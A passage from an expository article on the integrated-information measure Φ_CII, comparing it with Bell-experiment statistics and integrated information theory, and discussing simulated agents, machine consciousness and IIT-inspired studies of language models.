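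Physicists have also calculated the same divergence for real experiments. Van Dam, Gill and Grünwald, in *The statistical strength of nonlocality proofs*, define the strength of a Bell experiment as the KL divergence between the quantum predictions and the closest local theory. This is Φ_CII with measurement choices in place of present states and results in place of next states. They interpret it as the average evidence per trial against every local explanation. The strongest of the two-party experiments they compared yields 0.046 bits, far below the box's 0.415 bits, because quantum correlations are weaker than the box's. Φ_CII in general can be interpreted the same way. After 100 observed steps of the box, the data are (4/3)^100, or about three trillion, times as probable under the real system as under the closest split one.

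Langer and Ay's objection that the split model of Φ_CIS has no graph depends on allowing only ordinary hidden variables. *Theory-independent limits on correlations from generalised Bayesian networks* (Henson, Lal and Pusey, 2014) extends causal graphs by allowing other resources, such as quantum states or Popescu–Rohrlich boxes, in their place. With boxes allowed, the two-node split models of Φ_CIS and Φ_CII have the same graph. But nothing in a network of neurons or logic gates is known to behave like such a box without some influence between the nodes. An analyst who wants to compare a system with one that an ordinary environment could produce therefore has good reason to prefer Φ_CII.

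### How many hidden states are enough

Bell's setting also shows how many states W needs, a question Langer raised. A binary node can respond to its own state in four deterministic ways: keep it, reverse it, always go to 0 or always go to 1. If a node's response to W is partly random, one can move that randomness into W. Every split system is then a mixture of combinations of deterministic rules, with one rule for each node. There are 4^n combinations for n binary nodes, so 4^n states of W always suffice: 16 for two nodes, 64 for three and 1,024 for five. The 92 states in the two-node test and the 4,096 in the three-node test were more than enough, so any remaining gap there was either real or due to local minima.

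With all the combinations listed, only their weights are unknown:

Q(y | x) = Σₖ cₖ · [combination k turns x into y]

The bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The weights cₖ are nonnegative and add up to 1. Q depends linearly on them and the KL divergence is convex in Q, so every local minimum is global. The em-algorithm can still do the search if it keeps the rules fixed and updates the weights, starting with a positive weight for every combination.

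A result can also be certified. Van Dam and colleagues prove a condition that, in the notation used here, requires for every combination k

Σₓ P(x) · P(yₖ | x) / Q(yₖ | x) ≤ 1

where yₖ is the next state that combination k assigns to x. The sum must equal 1 for every combination with a positive weight. For the Popescu–Rohrlich box, eight of the sixteen combinations are right for three starting states, and their sum is 3 · (1/4) · (4/3) = 1. The other eight are right for only one, and their sum is 1/3. The split system found above is therefore the closest one. Random restarts of the em-algorithm never provide such a guarantee.

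Restricting W to a few states, as Langer recommends for applications, loses this advantage. The restricted model is not convex, because mixing two distributions that each need two hidden states can produce one that needs four. This explains why the closest split system jumped to a quite different one at several points when Langer and Ay followed a single run with two hidden states through rising values of β in the five-node network, whereas it changes gradually in the full model.

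Computing Φ_CIS is also a convex problem, because the Markov condition is a set of linear equations in Q(y | x). Five binary nodes give 32 × 32 = 1,024 unknowns, which a convex solver should handle, so the comparison that Langer and Ay had to leave out is probably feasible. For Φ_CII, the number of combinations passes a million at ten nodes and a trillion at twenty, so a restricted W and repeated restarts remain the practical choice at those sizes.

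## How the measure relates to integrated information theory and machine consciousness

Φ_CII takes its symbol and basic idea from integrated information theory (IIT), a theory of consciousness, but the quantities now used in IIT are quite different. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014) sets out version 3.0, and *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) sets out version 4.0. Both start from properties that every experience is supposed to have, such as being a unified whole with definite borders, and derive a requirement on physical mechanisms from each property. Version 4.0 has two main quantities. System integrated information, φ_s, measures how far a set of units acts as one whole, and determines which sets are conscious. Structure integrated information, Φ, measures how much consciousness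 such a set has. In version 3.0, a single Φ serves both purposes. Φ_CII is closer to version 4.0's φ_s than to its Φ, but the resemblance is loose.

### What IIT calculates instead

Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2023), in *System Integrated Information*, describe how to calculate φ_s. The calculation starts from the state s that the system is in now and finds the next state s′ on which the system has the strongest specific effect. It then cuts connections between the parts and compares the probability of s′ before and after the cut:

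φ_e = p(s′ | s) · log₂ [p(s′ | s) / p_cut(s′ | s)]

IIT applies a similar formula backwards, from s to its cause, and uses the smaller of the two values. The expression for φ_e has the same form as a single term of the KL divergence. Φ_CII sums such terms over every possible next state and averages the result over the present states. It also compares the system with the split system that fits best, whereas IIT replaces the severed connections with noise.

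IIT's proponents want a value for one state because they think that what exists for the system itself depends on the state it is in, not on an average calculated by an outside observer. In one of Albantakis and colleagues' examples, a network of five units has a Φ of 22.26 in one state and a somewhat lower Φ if one unit is off instead of on. If that unit is disabled, so that it could not have been on, Φ falls to 3.35. Φ_CII is a single average for the whole process. One can break it down by present state, but the parts are not values for those states in IIT's sense, because the closest split system has to fit all the states at once. In the Popescu–Rohrlich box, the state 00 has a divergence of 0.415 bits if all four states are equally frequent. The divergence of the same state is zero once the box has settled into its stationary distribution, although the mechanism has not changed.

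Φ_CII also differs from IIT in that it depends on how often each state occurs. IIT's probabilities describe what the system would do if someone set it to each of its states in turn, with equal weight, whereas Φ_CII uses the distribution that the system actually produces. Suppose that two nodes swap states, but always happen to be in the same state as each other. An observer sees each node keep its state, so Φ_CII is zero. Someone who sets the nodes to 0 and 1 will see them change to 1 and 0 and discover the connections. Langer's reason for not intervening is that an intervention changes the system and may misrepresent how it worked before. However, an analyst who can intervene could also use a uniform P(x) for Φ_CII, which would remove this difference.

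IIT has no counterpart to the hidden influence W. It assumes a complete description of the units, in which their next states are independent of one another given the present state of all of them. To calculate a system's effects, IIT holds the units outside the system fixed in their current state. This is closer to Φ_T, where the outside influence is known, than to Φ_CII. Langer and Ay set out to handle correlations from an unknown outside source, a problem that arises for IIT only when the analyst's description leaves something out.

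### Two systems on which they disagree

A one-way link shows how much the choice of cut matters. In the earlier example, where node 2 copies node 1 and node 1 takes random values, Φ_CII is 1 bit but φ_s is zero. Marshall and colleagues require every part of an integrated system both to affect the rest and to be affected by it, so their cuts have a direction. Nothing in this system affects node 1, so cutting the inputs to node 1 has no effect.

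Φ_CII could adopt the same rule. A split model that removes only the arrow from node 2 to node 1 contains the real system, so its value is zero, while removing only the opposite arrow gives 1 bit. Taking the smaller value would make the result agree with IIT. Langer and Ay don't need this rule because they want to measure the strength of the influences, including one-way ones.

According to IIT, purely feedforward systems are unconscious, however they behave, because their integrated information is zero. Albantakis and colleagues compare three networks that each count eight coins before opening a gate. Each network has three binary units, and all three networks respond identically to every input and run through equivalent cycles of eight internal states. Two of them have a φ_s of 2, but their Φ values are 21.01 and 3.64. In the third, one unit feeds forward to the other two and receives nothing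 back, so φ_s is zero and the network divides into three separate systems.

The other test uses four nodes in two unconnected pairs. The nodes in each pair swap states, and all starting states are equally likely. Each pair contributes 1 bit, as in the single swap, so Φ_CII is 2 bits. In IIT, φ_s is measured at the cut that changes the system least. Cutting between the pairs changes nothing, so the four nodes together have a φ_s of zero and count as two systems of two nodes each.

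Unlike IIT's φ_s, Φ_CII always separates every node from every other. Φ_CII is 5 bits in a ring of six nodes that copy their neighbours, and each additional node adds one bit. Albantakis and colleagues report a φ_s of 1.74 for a slightly noisy ring of six, and they note that a longer ring would have the same value. The value doesn't change because two cuts are enough to divide a ring of any size.

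One could treat groups of nodes as single nodes and take the lowest Φ_CII over all divisions into two groups, which would give zero for the unconnected pairs. A system of n nodes has 2^(n−1) − 1 such divisions, or 524,287 for 20 nodes, and each would need its own search for the closest split system. The division with the lowest raw value also tends to be one that cuts off a single small part. *Integrated information as a common signature of dynamical and information-processing complexity* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2022) deals with this in a related measure by dividing each value by the entropy of the less variable group before choosing the cut.

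Many overlapping subsets of the same brain could have a positive φ_s, so IIT also has a rule that counts only the one with the highest value. Albantakis and colleagues describe a six-unit network with a φ_s of 0.15, in which four of the units have a φ_s of 0.27 on their own. According to the theory, only those four form a conscious system. Φ_CII has no such rule, and choosing the set with the highest Φ_CII would not work. The two unconnected pairs score 2 bits together and 1 bit each, so this rule would select both pairs together, which do not form a whole according to IIT.

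Finally, IIT is supposed to explain what an experience is like as well as how much of it there is. Version 4.0 identifies an experience with a structure made up of all the system's distinctions and relations, and nothing in Φ_CII corresponds to this structure. A distinction is a subset of units with an irreducible cause and effect of its own, and a relation is an overlap between distinctions. Φ is the sum of the integrated information in the structure. The slightly noisy ring has six distinctions and a Φ of 7.65, while a more varied network of the same size has 27 distinctions, over 1.5 million relations and a Φ of 11,452.

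### Integration in simulated agents

Langer and Ay use integration as a measure of complexity. Langer calls a system complex if the whole is more than the sum of its parts, and in her thesis she attributes neither consciousness nor reasoning to the agents she simulates. She cites Heider and Simmel's 1944 experiment, in which people described moving geometrical shapes as if they were living beings, to show how easily one slips into such language. Mediano and colleagues argue more generally for separating IIT's mathematics from its claims about consciousness, which they think have kept many scientists away. In networks of 256 simulated oscillators, their own measure was zero when the oscillators were out of step and peaked at the transition to synchrony.

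In the thesis, Langer investigated when an agent needs an integrated controller, the part that acts as its brain. She measured the controller's integration with Φ_T rather than Φ_CII because she knew every influence on it. Her agents, like the later active inference agents, had to avoid the walls of a racetrack. Each had two binary sensors and four possible movements: fast forward, slow forward, left and right. Langer first sampled how movements change what the sensors detect. She then optimised the behaviour with planning as inference, a method that assumes success and infers which actions would make it most likely. For each of three types of agent, she ran the em-algorithm from 100 random starting distributions to search for strategies that would avoid the wall at the next two time steps.

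She varied the range of the sensors and applied twelve measures of information flow to the results. One measured morphological computation, the work the body and environment take over from the controller, as when a cat's flexible spine absorbs the force of a jump. Agents with poor sensors interacted badly with the racetrack and had highly integrated controllers. Integration was lower where morphological computation was higher.

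The agents with poor sensors had high integration, but it had almost no effect on their behaviour because little information passed from the controller to the movements. Langer therefore proposed multiplying the flow from the sensors to the controller, the integration within the controller and the flow from the controller to the movements. The product is zero if any of the three is zero. Integration alone is a poor guide to how much a controller contributes to an agent's behaviour.

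Langer's second set of experiments suggests that integration may help agents learn, even if well-adapted agents need little of it. Each agent had to predict what its sensors would detect next, and an agent that touched a wall was stuck until it had turned away. Some agents had access to the sampled relationship between movements and sensor readings. After the first few steps, almost no information flowed from their controllers to their movements. Others had to learn an internal model of the world. In those that became reasonably good at avoiding walls, the complexity of the controller was high in the first few steps and then declined steadily.

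To test whether the integration was needed, Langer also simulated agents whose controllers could not integrate information. These agents did significantly worse, and the few that succeeded combined information from the controller and the movements directly in their world model. Learning an accurate model therefore requires combining information somewhere, but not necessarily between the nodes that Φ_T measures. The link between high Φ_T and low free energy in the active inference agents is consistent with this, but it is a correlation among trained agents, so integration may not have improved their models.

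### From a high score to a conscious machine

Someone might still want to use Φ_CII as a test for consciousness in machines. The argument would go roughly like this:

1. The machine has a high Φ_CII.
2. If so, its parts strongly influence one another.
3. A system whose parts strongly influence one another has a high Φ in IIT's sense.
4. A system with a high Φ in IIT's sense is conscious.

A high Φ_CII shows influence between the parts only if any outside influence is independent of the system's present state. Suppose an outside coin toss sets node 1 now and node 2 one step later, and everything else is random. The nodes have no effect on each other, but the distribution is the same as for the one-way link, so Φ_CII is 1 bit. The assumption of independence is usually false for a robot, because its recent actions affect its surroundings and its inputs often persist from one step to the next.

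Strong influences do not guarantee a high Φ either. The one-way link and the unconnected pairs both have a positive Φ_CII, but IIT assigns both zero. Adding more unconnected pairs would raise Φ_CII without limit, but the whole would still have a φ_s of zero.

The premise that IIT is true is far from settled. Hoel (2026) writes in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* that there are hundreds of proposed theories of consciousness and no consensus on any of them. Some researchers combine several theories to estimate the probability that a given system is conscious. According to Hoel, the latest of these estimates range from 1 to 80 percent, depending on the assumptions.

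A low Φ_CII is not evidence that a machine lacks consciousness, just as a high one does not prove that it is conscious. Φ_CII can be zero even when nodes are connected, because the nodes never happened to differ or because a random influence masks the connection.

### Hardware or software

Even someone who accepts IIT has to decide which parts of a machine to measure. IIT's proponents insist on the physical units. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) consider a simple stored-program computer that perfectly simulates another system of logic units. According to IIT, the two can do the same things without having the same experience, whatever function the simulated system performs. Likewise, a digital computer that simulated every neuron in a human brain need not have the same experience as that brain.

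IIT allows for conscious machines. According to *The Problem with Phi*, Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch have claimed that an electronic device with brain-like wiring and dynamics would be conscious. *AI and Consciousness* says the theory implies that some current AI systems are conscious to a small degree.

Functionalists think that consciousness depends on how a system is organised, whatever it is made of. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, agree with IIT that this organisation must belong to the system itself, not to an observer's description of it. But they object that treating the hardware elements as the units is also an observer's choice. A combination of many elements might capture the system's own organisation better. They also question the rule that only the set of units with the highest value of integrated information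 counts. If a system can be conscious at more than one level of detail, a simulated brain could have experiences at the level of its simulated neurons, whatever happens in the transistors.

Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, argues against IIT's position using versions of a well-known thought experiment in which a person's neurons are replaced one at a time with devices that do the same job. The person's behaviour never changes, including what they say about their experience. If consciousness disappears along the way, they will go on sincerely reporting it. Shanahan does not conclude that IIT is wrong or that functionalism is right, and would wait for human-level AI before deciding whether to call it conscious. IIT's proponents can accept the awkward result, since they think consciousness depends on what a system is rather than what it does.

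Φ_CII cannot settle this dispute, because it depends only on the distribution of the variables the analyst chooses. If a program simulates two nodes that swap states, the simulated nodes have the same Φ_CII as physical ones. Kanai and Ma discuss a similar system in which, at each step, x takes the value of y and y becomes x XOR an input u. They compare it with an unfolded version that has a separate pair of components for each time step and no loops. If x, y and u are independent fair coin tosses and nobody observes u, Φ_CII between successive steps is 1 bit in both versions. If u is known, Φ_T is 2 bits in both.

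Kanai and Ma nevertheless distinguish the two versions. In the original, fixing the single component y affects every later step, while in the unfolded version someone would have to fix each copy of y separately. So under their functionalism, systems that behave alike are not necessarily equivalent. Like IIT, their functionalism requires knowing what would happen if someone intervened on the parts, which P(x, y) alone does not provide.

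### Language models

Two recent studies applied measures from IIT to language models, but neither used Φ_CII. In *Can "Consciousness" Be Observed from Large Language Model (LLM) Internal States?*, Li (2025) applied the measures of IIT 3.0 and 4.0 to models' internal representations of answers to tests of theory of mind, the ability to infer what other people know or believe. Li found no statistically significant signs of consciousness.

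Akbari, Sameti and colleagues (2026), in *Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs*, adapted Li's method to train a model. They reduced the representation of each token, a word or part of a word, to a few binary units and treated each pair of successive tokens as a transition between states. Rewarding the model for a high φ from IIT 4.0 worked poorly. They then rewarded intrinsic information, which IIT calculates at an earlier step. It measures how specifically a state determines its cause and its effect, but not whether the system is integrated. With careful tuning, this reward shortened answers on unfamiliar tasks by up to 31 percent at about the same accuracy. Akbari and colleagues say that such features do not make a model conscious.

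The units and probabilities in this method differ greatly from what IIT requires. IIT requires physical units and transition probabilities found by setting those units to every state. This method uses features of a representation as its units and takes the transition probabilities from generated text. One of the model's original answers was 151 tokens long, which gives 150 transitions, too few to cover the 1,024 states of even ten binary units.

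Φ_CII may not be a better choice for such data, even though it works with observed transitions, because it assumes that W is not a common influence on X and Y. Each token's representation depends on all of the preceding text, and so does the next one's, so the text influences both X and Y. The measure could therefore be well above zero even if the representation of one token had no effect on the next.
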